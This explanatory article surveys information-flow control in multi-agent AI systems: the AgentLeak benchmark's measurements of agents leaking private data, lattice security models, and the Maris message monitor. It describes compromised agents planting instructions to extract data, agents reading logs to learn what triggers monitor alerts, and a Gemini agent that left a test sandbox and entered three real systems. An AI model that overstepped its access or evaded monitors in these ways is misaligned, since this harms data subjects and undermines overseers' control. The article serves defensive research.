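# Controlling which information reaches which agents and overseers in multi-agent AI systems

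## Who can learn what in a system of AI agents

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together. Each agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can plan, act and observe the results. Usually one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task and passes the parts to the others, along with whatever information each part seems to need. Copies of that information often end up in memory stores and logs, where other agents, automated checks and staff can read them. Such a system can fail by letting information reach an agent that should not have it, or by not getting information to a person who needs it to step in.

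Much of the theory of controlling who can learn what in a computer system dates from the 1970s, when the US defence sector wanted computers that people with different clearances could share. Agents complicate the problem because, as *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) points out, they choose what to put in their messages from learned behaviour, and no programmer has specified that choice.

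### One booking at a clinic

Suppose a clinic uses three agents to manage its appointments. An orchestrator corresponds with patients, a records agent searches the medical records, and a scheduling agent reads and changes a calendar hosted by an outside company. A monitor, an automated check that in this case is another language model, reads the agents' activity and sends alerts to the practice manager. The manager is the system's overseer, the person responsible for watching it and authorized to intervene.

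A patient with a heart condition writes to ask for a follow-up appointment, preferably in the afternoon. The orchestrator sends the records agent a handoff (a message by which one agent passes a task and its context to another) asking what kind of appointment the patient needs. The records agent queries the database, which returns the whole file, including diagnoses, medication, insurance number and old letters. It replies that the patient needs thirty minutes with a cardiologist within two weeks. The orchestrator saves the preference for afternoons in shared memory, a store that several agents can read from or write to across tasks, and hands the booking to the scheduling agent. The scheduling agent searches the calendar, books a slot and writes a letter. The patient receives a confirmation. Throughout, the system logs each agent's trace, the time-ordered record of its inputs, reasoning,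 tool calls and outputs.

That one booking can use eight channels, where a channel is any path by which information moves. Seven of them follow El Yagoubi and colleagues' list. This section adds the alert because it reaches someone who can stop the system.

| Channel | What it carries in this booking | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The confirmation | The patient |
| Messages between agents | Handoffs and replies | The agents at either end |
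| Tool inputs | The database query, the calendar search, the booking itself | The calling agent and whoever runs the tool, including the calendar company |
| Tool results | The patient's full file, the free slots | The calling agent |
| Shared memory | The note about afternoons | All three agents, now and in later bookings |
| Log | The traces of all three agents | The monitor, the manager, engineers who maintain the system |
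| Files | The appointment letter | The patient, reception staff, any agent with access to the folder |
| Alert | The monitor's warning, if it raises one | The manager |

The patient sees the confirmation and the letter, and an auditor who checked only what the system sends out would see the same. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a very similar real case, in which a scheduling agent in a healthcare workflow returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. Nobody had attacked the system. Popular software for building agent systems makes such leaks easy to cause by accident. In CrewAI, messages between agents carry the full context of the task, and in MetaGPT every agent in a workflow can see the others' messages. In the benchmark's tests, agents put protected details into messages to one another far more often than into final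 answers.

### Agents, monitors and people as readers

The readers in the table differ in what they can do with what they read. An agent takes text into its context, and anything there can shape its next message or tool call. A monitor typically reads more than any single agent, but it only needs the power to raise an alert. If the monitor is a language model, text planted in a trace may mislead it, as it may mislead an agent. People read little and slowly, so the manager will never go through the whole log. She sees only what an alert contains and what she looks up. However, she can call the cardiologist, and she is responsible for the outcome.

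These readers have conflicting interests in the log. The manager needs a full trace to be able to find out next month that a diagnosis went to the calendar company, but a full trace also contains a copy of everything that the clinic restricts elsewhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues therefore count logs among the channels that cross the system's boundary, and they restrict them even where an agent briefly needs the same information in a message. Engineers and logging suppliers are the obvious unintended readers, but agents can read logs too. If the clinic lets the scheduling agent consult the log to find out why yesterday's booking failed, that agent can also find the patient's file there and work out which actions set off alerts.

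Lipner's older design for business computing handles half of this. As Sandhu describes it in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, every program may add entries to the audit trail, no program may alter existing ones, and only system managers may read it. Under such a rule, agents can neither search the log for information nor change the record of their own actions. The clinic still has to decide how much of a patient's file belongs in the log, which is hard because the more it removes, the less the manager can reconstruct.

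### Access control, and where it stops

Access control is the set of rules for who may read or change a given item. The standard picture is a matrix with a row for each reader and a column for each item. Each cell lists the permitted operations. The clinic's matrix might look like this.

| | Medical records | Calendar | Shared memory | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | – | – | read, write | add entries |
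| Records agent | read | – | read, write | add entries |
| Scheduling agent | – | read, write | read, write | add entries |
| Monitor | – | – | read | read |
| Manager | read | read, write | read, write | read |

These rules keep the scheduling agent from reading the medical records, but they don't stop the records agent from copying a diagnosis into shared memory, which the scheduling agent is allowed to read. The scheduling agent can then learn the diagnosis even though every access check passes.

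Sandhu explains the gap with three users. Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick can copy the contents into a new file and, as the owner of the copy, let Harry read it. This can happen even if Dick is loyal, because he may be using a text editor written by Harry that works as expected but secretly makes the copy, a trick known as a Trojan horse. An agent that picks up hidden instructions from a document it has to read is in much the same position as Dick.

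Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) argue in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that the clinic could not fix this with access control alone, however carefully it chose its readers. It would have to give the records only to programs that never pass them on improperly, and access control cannot identify those programs. It is also hard to work out the consequences of an access matrix. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, cites a result by Harrison and colleagues that whether an access right will leak to a given process may be undecidable in general, which means that no procedure can answer the question in every case.

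Information-flow control instead limits where data and anything derived from it may go after someone has read the data.

### Labels and how they combine

A system tracks data by attaching labels that state how confidential or how trustworthy the data is. In 1976 Denning published the mathematics that most later work uses. It requires a finite set of labels, an order on them, and an operation for combining two labels. A ≤ B means that information with label A may flow to a place with label B, so B is at least as strict as A.

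The military's levels are ranked in a single order from unclassified to top secret, but sets of categories suit a clinic better. Public information has the empty set { } as its label, a diagnosis has {medical}, and an unpaid invoice has {billing}. Information may flow from one set to any other set that contains it. Neither {medical} nor {billing} contains the other, so nothing may flow between them.

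Now let an agent write a summary that draws on both the diagnosis and the invoice. Its label is the join of the two, written A ⊔ B: the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. In this case that is {medical, billing}. Two conditions define the join exactly:

- A ≤ A ⊔ B and B ≤ A ⊔ B;
- if A ≤ C and B ≤ C, then A ⊔ B ≤ C.

The summary thus keeps every restriction on its sources, and a reader cleared for both sources may read it. The number of possible labels doubles with each new category, though real systems use few of them. Sandhu mentions a military scheme with four levels and eight categories, which allows 1,024 labels and uses 21.

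Someone still has to decide which inputs contributed to a given output. For a program whose workings are unknown, Sandhu makes the worst-case assumption that information flows from everything it reads to everything it writes. This assumption fits language models, since a reply can depend on anything in the context, and designs that track labels through agent systems start from it too. An agent can also learn something from the absence of a change or a message. In Denning's example, "if a = 0 then b := 0", if b was not zero beforehand, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even when the instruction changed nothing. Likewise, if the records agent contacts the scheduling agent only about urgent cases, the scheduling agent can infer from a morning without messages that nobody on the list is urgent.

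Applied strictly, these rules would stop the clinic from booking anything. "Thirty minutes with a cardiologist within two weeks" comes from the medical file, so it carries the label {medical}, and the scheduling agent may not read it. Sabelfeld and Myers call the general problem label creep. Labels computed as a program runs tend only to get stricter, until results are labelled too strictly for their intended use. The usual remedy is declassification, an authorised relaxation of a confidentiality label. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, models it as a trusted "downgrader" through which information may move to a lower level, while direct flow to that level remains forbidden. The clinic's downgrader could be a small program that passes on only an appointment length, a specialty and a deadline. Even then, the word "cardiologist" reveals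 something about the patient, and the clinic has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### Rules for secrecy, rules for trust

The best-known rules built on ordered labels go back to Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*. Give every program s and every item o a confidentiality label L. In Sandhu's formulation:

- s may read o only if L(o) ≤ L(s);
- s may write to o only if L(s) ≤ L(o).

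A program can therefore read at its own level or below and write at its own level or above. If the records agent runs at {medical}, it can read the patient's file but cannot write to a public area of shared memory. Any copy it makes is stored under the label {medical}, where the scheduling agent cannot read it. This protection works only between different labels, so two agents that both run at {medical} can pass each other any patient's file, whether or not the task calls for it.

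The rule on writing applies to programs, not people. Sandhu reasons that a person with a secret clearance can be trusted to keep secrets out of an unclassified memo, whereas a program may contain a Trojan horse. Agents write memos as employees do, but they can also absorb hostile instructions, so the rule for programs suits them better. The model also distinguishes users from the programs that run on their behalf. A person with top-secret clearance may start a program at a lower level, and the manager can likewise start the scheduling agent without giving it her own access to the records.

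Nothing in these rules stops a program at a low level from writing into a more secret file and damaging it. Biba's model, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), deals with that by turning the rules round. Each program and item gets a second label I for integrity, meaning how far one can trust it not to be corrupt. In the strict version:

- s may read o only if I(s) ≤ I(o);
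- s may write to o only if I(o) ≤ I(s);
- s may call on another program t only if I(t) ≤ I(s).

Untrusted material then cannot reach trusted parts of the system. The strict version is far too restrictive for a booking system, because a patient's message is untrusted text and some agent has to read it. MITRE also describes a "low-water mark" version, in which a program may read anything but its integrity drops to that of the least trustworthy item it has read. The orchestrator could then read the patient's message, but could no longer hand a task to a scheduling agent of higher integrity. MITRE conceded that in practice a program can lose access to things it needs to change, and that only a restart restores its integrity.

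A clinic that wants to protect both secrecy and integrity needs a separate label for each on every item. Sandhu shows that if one label serves both purposes, the combined rules let a program read and write only at its own level.

Keeping to the reading and writing rules does not guarantee that nothing leaks. A secret program can take up a great deal of memory, or very little, and a program without clearance can notice the difference and decode it. Security researchers call such a path a covert channel. Non-interference, a condition that Goguen and Meseguer introduced, covers these paths as well because it looks only at results: one party does not interfere with another if nothing it does changes what the other sees. Rushby states it as a comparison between two runs of a system,

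output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

Here s₀ is the starting state, α is a sequence of actions by all parties, and a is an action through which an observer, dom(a), looks at the system. The function "purge" deletes from α all actions by parties that must not influence that observer. If the observer can tell the full run from the purged one, it has received information from those parties. If the clinic's morning were replayed without the records agent, the scheduling agent would see a difference, because it would no longer receive the appointment lengths. Full non-interference would forbid the service itself, so Rushby's version for downgraders permits influence only through the named intermediary. Language models make the comparison harder because they can answer the same request differently each time, so a tester would have to compare the distribution of answers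 over many runs.

### What each recipient ought to receive

The models above take the labels as given, so they leave open whether a cardiologist, a calendar company or a practice manager ought to see a diagnosis. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), holds that a flow of personal information respects privacy if it follows the norms of its setting, such as health care, and violates privacy otherwise. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five things one has to specify to judge a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions on passing it along.

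By that test, the diagnosis may go to the cardiologist but not to the calendar company. Data minimisation is a blunter principle that gives each recipient only the information its task requires. El Yagoubi and colleagues apply it to agents that all belong to one organisation and may all be trustworthy, whereas confidentiality ordinarily means keeping outsiders out. They link it to the "minimum necessary" standard in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and to European and Quebec data protection law. For each channel, they list the fields that the task allows. A scheduling agent gets the patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis.

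*AgentLeak* takes its definition of privacy from Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, but Nissenbaum rejects equating privacy with minimisation. She sees nothing wrong with information moving, as long as it moves appropriately. The difference matters to the clinic's manager because booking an appointment doesn't require a detailed trace, so a strict minimiser would delete the record she needs when something goes wrong. Minimisation is compatible with oversight only if the clinic counts oversight as one of the tasks.

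### Knowing and acting

Permission to know something and permission to act on it are separate, though systems often grant them together. In Help Net Security's interview *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring software company Coralogix, argues that more context should add to an agent's knowledge without adding to its authority. His company places a check between the agent and its tools that compares each proposed action with the agent's identity, the target, the sensitivity of the data and the current authorisation. The check may let a read-only query through, hold a change for approval and block a destructive command. Assaraf has a product to sell, and the interview includes no test results, but his reasoning is sound because an instruction in a prompt cannot enforce the limit it describes. He cites a Gemini agent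 that was supposed to stay inside a controlled cybersecurity test, but gained internet access through a configuration error and entered three real systems before it stopped.

An agent can do harm with what it knows even when the two permissions are kept apart. MITRE defined observation as a test of information that leads the observer into one state or another, so that the observer "can make a choice based on the observed information". On this definition, reading matters because it may change what the reader does. A receptionist who sees a diagnosis they should not have seen has harmed the patient's privacy, and the harm may go no further. The scheduling agent is also allowed to change the calendar. If it learns that a patient has missed three appointments, it may start giving that patient the worst slots, even though no record has left the clinic.

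Some of the most important information is not personal. Rules about patient data would not restrict a note in shared memory that the clinic will replace the scheduling agent on Friday, because the note breaches nobody's privacy. But the note reaches an agent that can make state changes, which are changes to things that agents depend on, such as files, permissions, plans or whether an agent is still running. What an agent should be able to learn is therefore a question of safety as well as privacy, and the answer depends on which tools the agent has. The risk for the manager is that she learns too little. She has the authority to stop all three agents, but it is no use if the alert goes to an inbox that nobody opens.

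## What cooperating agents disclose to one another: the AgentLeak benchmark

In the clinic example, the records agent read a patient's whole file and passed on only an appointment length, a specialty and a deadline. Real agents often pass on much more. El Yagoubi and colleagues built AgentLeak to measure how often this happens. Between October 2025 and January 2026 they ran it on five models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, and two from OpenAI, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

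### How the benchmark works

AgentLeak has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. Half contain no attack. In the other half, an attacker either plants misleading material where the agents will read it or controls part of the system. Each scenario has a task, such as booking a follow-up appointment and checking the patient's insurance, and a "vault" of private data that the agents can see. The median vault holds 29 fields. The agents may share only the fields in an "allowed set". Two experts from the domain rated how necessary each field was for the task, and a field entered the allowed set only if both thought the task definitely or probably required it. The median allowed set has three fields.

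Every model ran every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as an orchestrator with one worker. Timeouts or incomplete recordings eliminated 21 runs, leaving 4,979 traces that each cover both versions. The software can record all seven of the benchmark's channels, but the researchers evaluated only three at scale: final outputs, messages between agents and shared memory. They tested tool inputs and logs on 100 scenarios per model, and covered tool results and files only in a demonstration.

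The definition of a leak is short. Let V be the vault, A the allowed set and C₁ to C₇ the channels. A leak occurs when there is a field v that is in V but not in A, and a channel Cⱼ, such that

sim(v, content(Cⱼ)) > τ.

The function sim measures how closely the channel's content matches the field's meaning, and τ is a threshold of 0.72. Suppose the orchestrator writes to the scheduling agent: "Please book Maria Lopez for an afternoon within two weeks. She has heart failure, so this can't slip." Her name and her preference for afternoons are in A, but her diagnosis is not. Even if the vault holds the diagnosis only as a numerical code, the message conveys the same fact, so it scores above the threshold and counts as a leak. Without the second sentence, the message would leak nothing and the scheduling agent could still book the appointment.

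To find leaks, a program first searches for marker strings that the researchers planted in the vault, then for recognisable formats such as social security numbers. A language model then looks for paraphrases. On 1,000 labelled passages, the two pattern searches alone caught 18% of leaks, and adding the language model raised this to 93%. An expert who reviewed 100 of the detections agreed with 94.

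### Cleaner outputs, more exposure

| Share of traces with at least one leak | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Adding a second agent reduced leaks in the final outputs, but it also opened two channels that a lone agent does not have, messages between agents and shared memory, and these leaked more than the outputs did. Every trace with a leak in memory also had one in a message or an output, so counting memory did not raise the total number of traces with a leak.

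It is less clear why the outputs improved. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that dividing the work reduces the demands on any single output. They also concede that the orchestrator received a more structured version of the task, which may have shortened its answers whether or not it worked with another agent.

Models may also write differently to software than to people. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which four of the same models received identical private data and rules, and only the sentence describing the recipient changed. In plain text, the models leaked data in 83.3% of replies to a human user and 94.8% of replies to an AI agent. These rates are high because the requests were adversarial; milder requests produced leaks 12% of the time. The difference between recipients almost vanished when the models had to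 write in JSON, a structured data format. In a follow-up, GPT-4o disclosed an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The last two figures were statistically indistinguishable, so any technical-sounding recipient may have much the same effect as an agent. A similar follow-up on Llama 3.3 found no significant effect.

An auditor who read only AgentLeak's final outputs would have passed 2,076 traces, 41.7% of the total, in which a message or a memory entry had leaked. The paper describes this figure as the share of violations that such an audit misses, which understates the problem. The auditor would have missed about 61% of the traces that leaked anywhere. Healthcare had the highest rate of hidden leaks, at 62.4% of its traces, compared with 24.6% in corporate administration.

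All five models leaked more often in messages than in outputs, but by very different margins.

| Model | Final output | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |

Of the five models, GPT-4o leaked the second least in outputs, but only Mistral Large leaked more in messages. In the smaller test of other channels, agents sent protected data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, and protected data appeared in logs even more often.

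Messages leaked about as often without an attack (69.3% of traces) as with a weak attacker (70.6%) or a strong one (66.3%). When the researchers tried four popular frameworks for building agent systems on scenarios without attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. They attributed the gap between these rates and the main test's 68.8% to the attacks in the main test, but its attack-free traces leaked just as often as the others. Something else in the set-up must account for the gap, perhaps the choice of scenarios. The 68.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often deployed systems leak, though messages leaked more than outputs for every model and domain in the main test.

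### What the defences achieved and what they cost

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested common defences on a set of attack-free scenarios chosen to put them under strain.

| Defence | Leaks in final outputs | Leaks in messages and memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Privacy instructions in the prompt | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for the agents | 22% | 28% |
| Output sanitizer | 1% | 31% |
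| LlamaGuard | 6% | 30% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |

The output sanitizer removes private data from what the user sees and doesn't process the agents' messages to each other, so it could not have reduced leaks in those messages. The privacy instructions are a better test because the agents could see them while writing to each other. The instructions cut leaks in outputs by more than half but barely affected leaks elsewhere.

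The researchers then built a prototype that masked protected fields in messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion fell by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.2), from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some tasks needed the data that the prototype masked. In 50 other scenarios designed to test this trade-off, task completion was between 35% and 65% when agents were banned from sharing any sensitive data.

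The prototype masked everything outside the allowed set, which the benchmark supplies along with the vault. A real filter would not have that set. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, tested filters that had to find the private data themselves. Simple redaction, which removes everything the detector flags, still left 28.3% of protected items accessible to unauthorized recipients and preserved only 20.5% of permitted disclosures. Their own filter, RECONS, first checks whether the rules allow the recipient to have the item. It left 29.25% of protected items accessible to unauthorized recipients but preserved 94.1% of permitted disclosures.

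This is thin evidence for checking the recipient, because only 10 of the 405 test scenarios contained anything the agents were permitted to disclose. A simpler version of the filter, which used a fixed list of permitted fields and ignored the recipient, let through 29.81% and preserved every permitted disclosure. Most of the gain therefore came from having a list at all. Detection was the main obstacle, since the detector had never flagged 95.5% of the data that got past RECONS. Facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, got through 55.7% of the time. Ogundoyin and Ikram did not measure whether the agents still completed their tasks.

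### Is unnecessary sharing a leak?

AgentLeak counts the remark about Maria Lopez's heart failure as a leak even if both agents belong to the clinic and nobody else reads the message.

El Yagoubi and colleagues defend this choice by separating three events: an agent shares more than its task requires, the extra copies make a later breach more likely, and someone obtains the data without authorisation. They measure the first and do not claim that it amounts to the third. They count it because messages end up in logs and memory, where they may stay for a long time, and because an attacker who takes over one agent gains everything the others have told it. They add that the data protection laws they cite, read strictly, may already forbid such sharing, but they accept that an organisation that fully trusts its agents and secures its logs might tolerate it.

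The best argument for a narrower definition is that the formula does not include the recipient. If the records agent mentions the diagnosis to a second clinical agent that already has access to the same file, the message counts as a leak when the diagnosis is outside the task's allowed set, even though the second agent could have looked it up. The scoring is also all or nothing, so a single disallowed phone number made a trace count as leaking just as a full medical history did. With a median of 29 fields in the vault and three in the allowed set, agents typically had about 26 fields they could leak. AgentLeak defines a score weighted by severity but does not report it, because the main recordings showed only whether a channel had leaked, not which fields.

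Unlike AgentLeak, *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) treats internal exposure and recoverable leakage as separate quantities. A diagnosis in an internal message is an exposure, and it becomes leakage when someone can recover it from a channel they can observe. Separating the two is better for a security team deciding which problem to fix first. AgentLeak's measure suits a compliance officer who wants to know whether agents practise data minimisation. These models mostly do not.

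*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) counts only disclosures that are inappropriate in their context. The study simulated 4,410 pairings of two agents, each with its own memories of a user, and used GPT-5 to judge which facts were appropriate to share for each task. On average, the leakiest model disclosed 4.7% of the facts it should have withheld, and the least leaky disclosed 0.8%. These percentages are shares of facts rather than of conversations, so they cannot be compared with AgentLeak's 68.8%. The least leaky model also shared only 24.5% of the facts that the task required, compared with 45.6% for the leakiest, and no model combined high completeness with low leakage. Leakage increased in longer conversations and was up to three times as high after six turns as after one. The study tested only open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, so larger models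 may manage the trade-off better.

### Newer models and larger teams

The five models in AgentLeak all date from 2024, and two agents make a very small team. In October 2026 Ogundoyin and Ikram published results for 485 of the same scenarios with newer models and up to ten agents. They asked how often a protected fact reached an agent that was not in the original pair. Without an attack, this happened in the following share of runs, depending on how the agents were connected:

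| Model | Runs in which an added agent received the fact |
|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 9.3–11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4–23.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3–49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.1–65.8% |

Newer models are not reliably more discreet, since GPT-5-mini did worse than the older Llama 3.3. Gemini-3.7-Flash did best, but mainly with structured data. In a seven-agent hierarchy, it almost never forwarded social security or account numbers, but it forwarded internal notes 36.4% of the time and criminal histories 63.6% of the time. Neither GPT-5-mini nor Gemini-3.7-Flash is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the results do not show how those models would behave.

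The rates also depend on a rule Ogundoyin and Ikram set in advance, that no added agent was authorised to receive the protected data. A designer who adds a seventh agent to a real system would normally decide what it needs to know. The table therefore shows how far information spreads by default, and a sensible policy might permit some of that spread.

The framework affected leak rates even more than the model did. With the same model and the same scenarios, the leak rate was 43.4% in AutoGen and 0.29% in Google ADK. LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI leaked at rates between 21% and 26%, while Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex and the OpenAI Agents SDK stayed below 0.7%. Some of the low rates may be partly due to garbled data, since agents in LlamaIndex reproduced values correctly in only 36% of the cases the researchers could check. But the gap between high-leak and low-leak frameworks remained when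 they counted only exact values. This contradicts AgentLeak's conclusion that the problem is much the same across frameworks, which was based on four of them.

One likely reason is the way frameworks carry information from agent to agent. In AutoGen, a fact sent through an intermediary reaches the next agent only if the intermediary repeats it. In a seven-agent hierarchy, added agents received the fact in 34% of runs when at least one of them had direct contact with the agent that first held it, and in 2.8% when all of them depended on a relay. In LangGraph, which keeps a shared state that later agents can read, the figures were 55.9% and 60.3%. Ogundoyin and Ikram caution that differences in scheduling or execution might also contribute.

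### Harmless messages that add up

The tests so far have covered private facts that appear in a single place, but two messages can together reveal a fact that neither contains. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a clinic appointment, one at nine and one at ten. One coin toss decides who comes first, and a second decides which appointment is for chemotherapy. The reception agent learns from the scheduling agent that Ana comes at nine, and from the records agent that the nine o'clock appointment is for chemotherapy. Either message alone leaves the chance that Ana has cancer at 50%, but both together raise it to 100%.

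Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If M₁ and M₂ are the two messages and D is whether Ana is the chemotherapy patient, then I(M₁; D) = 0 and I(M₂; D) = 0, but I(M₁, M₂; D) = 1. A filter that checked each message separately for Ana's diagnosis would let both through. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, study the same danger with an adversary who questions several agents in turn. One agent might know which name belongs to a customer number, and another which device that customer bought.

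Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ask how such leaks grow when agents work in a line. Agent i holds a secret Sᵢ, receives the previous agent's output Oᵢ₋₁ and passes on its own output Oᵢ. Each agent meets a local limit on what its output reveals about its own secret, I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ. If the secrets are independent, and later agents learn of earlier secrets only through the outputs, then the final output satisfies

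I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²ε₂ + … + εₙ.

With the same limit ε for everyone, the right-hand side is (2ⁿ − 1)ε, which roughly doubles with each new agent.

For example, three agents might each add one yes-or-no answer to a message before passing it on. The first records whether a case is urgent, the second whether the patient owes money, and the third whether the patient needs an interpreter. If the answers are independent and yes is as likely as no, each agent stays within a one-bit limit by revealing one bit about its own secret, but the final message reveals three bits.

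For this case Asif and Amiri's formula gives a maximum of seven bits, which is needlessly high. Their own assumptions support a tighter limit. Start with the last agent:

I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) = I(Oₙ; Sₙ) + I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁ | Sₙ) ≤ εₙ + I(Oₙ₋₁; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁).

The inequality holds because the last agent learns about the earlier secrets only through Oₙ₋₁, and its own secret is independent of them. Repeating the step for each earlier agent gives ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ, or three bits in the example. Leakage can therefore add up from agent to agent, but under these assumptions it cannot double at each step. The formula also gives no good reason to follow Asif and Amiri's recommendation to guard the first agents more strictly than the last. A designer who wants to cap the total at one bit across five agents can allow each a fifth of a bit.

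Their experiments do not support the doubling. The formula concerns what the final output reveals about all the agents' secrets, but the experiments estimated what each agent reveals about its own secret and averaged the results. On medical questions with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this average rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, which Asif and Amiri read as support for the formula. The experiments better support their remedy, a training penalty on leakage, which cut the average to 0.06 with two agents and 0.14 with five. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by six percentage points in both cases.

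The assumption that secrets are independent rarely holds in a clinic, where several agents hold facts about the same patient. In Ana's case, no single message revealed anything about her diagnosis, so even a very strict limit on each message would not have helped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a counterpart can draw inferences from what an agent refuses or concedes over several rounds, so checking individual messages is only a partial solution.

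How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for it in 172,949 pairs of agents' views and found no case in which two agents could together work out a protected fact that neither had. Their scenarios came from AgentLeak, which was not designed to split secrets into complementary pieces, so the result is weak evidence about systems whose databases do fit together that way. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, lists leakage through composition as one of the two risks with the least protection. Information-flow control is the only type of control in the survey that addresses both.

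## Filters on messages between agents: Maris and 1-2-3 Check

In AgentLeak's tests, telling agents to respect privacy hardly changed what they wrote to one another. A designer can instead check the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. The strictest version is a reference monitor, a component that every message must pass through and that can allow, block or alter it. The clinic's monitor is weaker because it can send alerts but cannot hold anything back.

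NIST, the US standards agency, requires a reference monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely (reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*). Whether a monitor for agents meets the first two requirements depends on where it runs. *Kairos* (2026) notes that a monitor placed where agents call their tools can check only the actions they declare, so Kairos runs on the host machine and checks everything that goes in or out. ARM, the monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026), checks tool calls, but it runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, and the agent can reach the tools only through ARM.

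### How Maris checks a message

Maris is a reference monitor for messages between agents as well as for tool calls. It was first built into AG2, a framework that grew out of AutoGen, and then into LangGraph. HospitalGPT, one of the systems used to test it, illustrates the problem Maris addresses. An epidemiologist agent decides which patients to contact, such as people aged 45 to 65 at risk of diabetes. A data analyst agent finds them in the database, an outreach agent texts them, and a supervisor agent coordinates the work. The agents talk in a group chat, so when the analyst posts patients' names and phone numbers, every agent receives them.

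Before the system runs, a language model drafts a set of message types from the agents' roles and the task. A "patient query result", for instance, has fields for the patient's ID, first name and phone number. The developer then writes policies, each consisting of a name, a logical formula and an action. This formula keeps patient details from the epidemiologist:

`NOT send_patient_query_results(from, "epidemiologist", patient_id, first_name, phone)`

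The action can block the message, mask certain fields, or deliver the message and log a warning. Formulas can also refer to past events. Another HospitalGPT policy allows text messages to patients only if an agent queried the database within the previous 3,600 seconds, so that the hospital does not contact people who have since opted out.

Developers may find this notation hard to write, so Maris can use a language model to translate rules from plain English. GPT-4o translated two rules ten times each. All 20 formulas caught the violations they should have, but one also blocked legitimate work because it lacked quotation marks around an agent's name.

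When an agent sends a message, Maris does the following:

1. It checks that the message fits one of the agreed types. If a field is missing or has the wrong kind of content, the agent gets an error and tries again.
2. It makes a separate record of the message for each recipient, and for each patient if the message contains a list.
3. It adds these records to the history of earlier messages and tool calls, and a program called MonPoly tests the result against the policies.
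4. If a policy is violated, it carries out the policy's action before delivery. Masking replaces the contents of a field with "[MASKED]".

Maris checks each recipient separately, so the outreach agent can receive the phone numbers while the epidemiologist receives only placeholders. In an AG2 group chat, the check runs in the manager that broadcasts messages. If the developer has fixed in advance which agents send messages to which, it runs in each agent's messaging code. LangGraph represents agents as nodes in a graph, and Maris intercepts whatever passes along the edges between them.

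Rules that use the history can also partly address messages that are harmless separately but revealing together. For example, once a clinic's reception agent knows that Ana has the nine o'clock appointment, a rule could forbid it to learn what the appointment is for. Somebody would have to foresee that combination to write the rule, though. FORGE, the rule engine in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), also uses history to track provenance. Its rules can depend on which model call produced a message, which exchange between agents led to an action and who approved it.

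### What Maris stopped

The developers considered attacks from inside the system, by a compromised agent, and from outside, through a tool, a model or a user. A passive attacker only records the messages it receives, while an active one also plants instructions asking for private data. The developers simulated these attacks with a compromised agent, and separately tested the rules on timing and consent by altering timestamps or consent records.

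Besides HospitalGPT, the tests included OptiGuide, which answers questions about a coffee company's supply chain, and Travel Agent, which books flights and hotels. Each system had 20 tasks, and all agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| System and policy | Violations without Maris | Violations with Maris | Tasks completed with Maris |
|---|---|---|---|
| HospitalGPT: no patient details for the epidemiologist or supervisor | 80% passive, 75% active | 0% | 100% |
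| HospitalGPT: no text messages based on old data | not reported | 0% | not applicable |
| OptiGuide: no supplier data after consent is withdrawn | not reported | 0% | not applicable |
| Travel Agent: flight and hotel agents do not see each other's customer data | 100% passive, 100% active | 0% | 100% |
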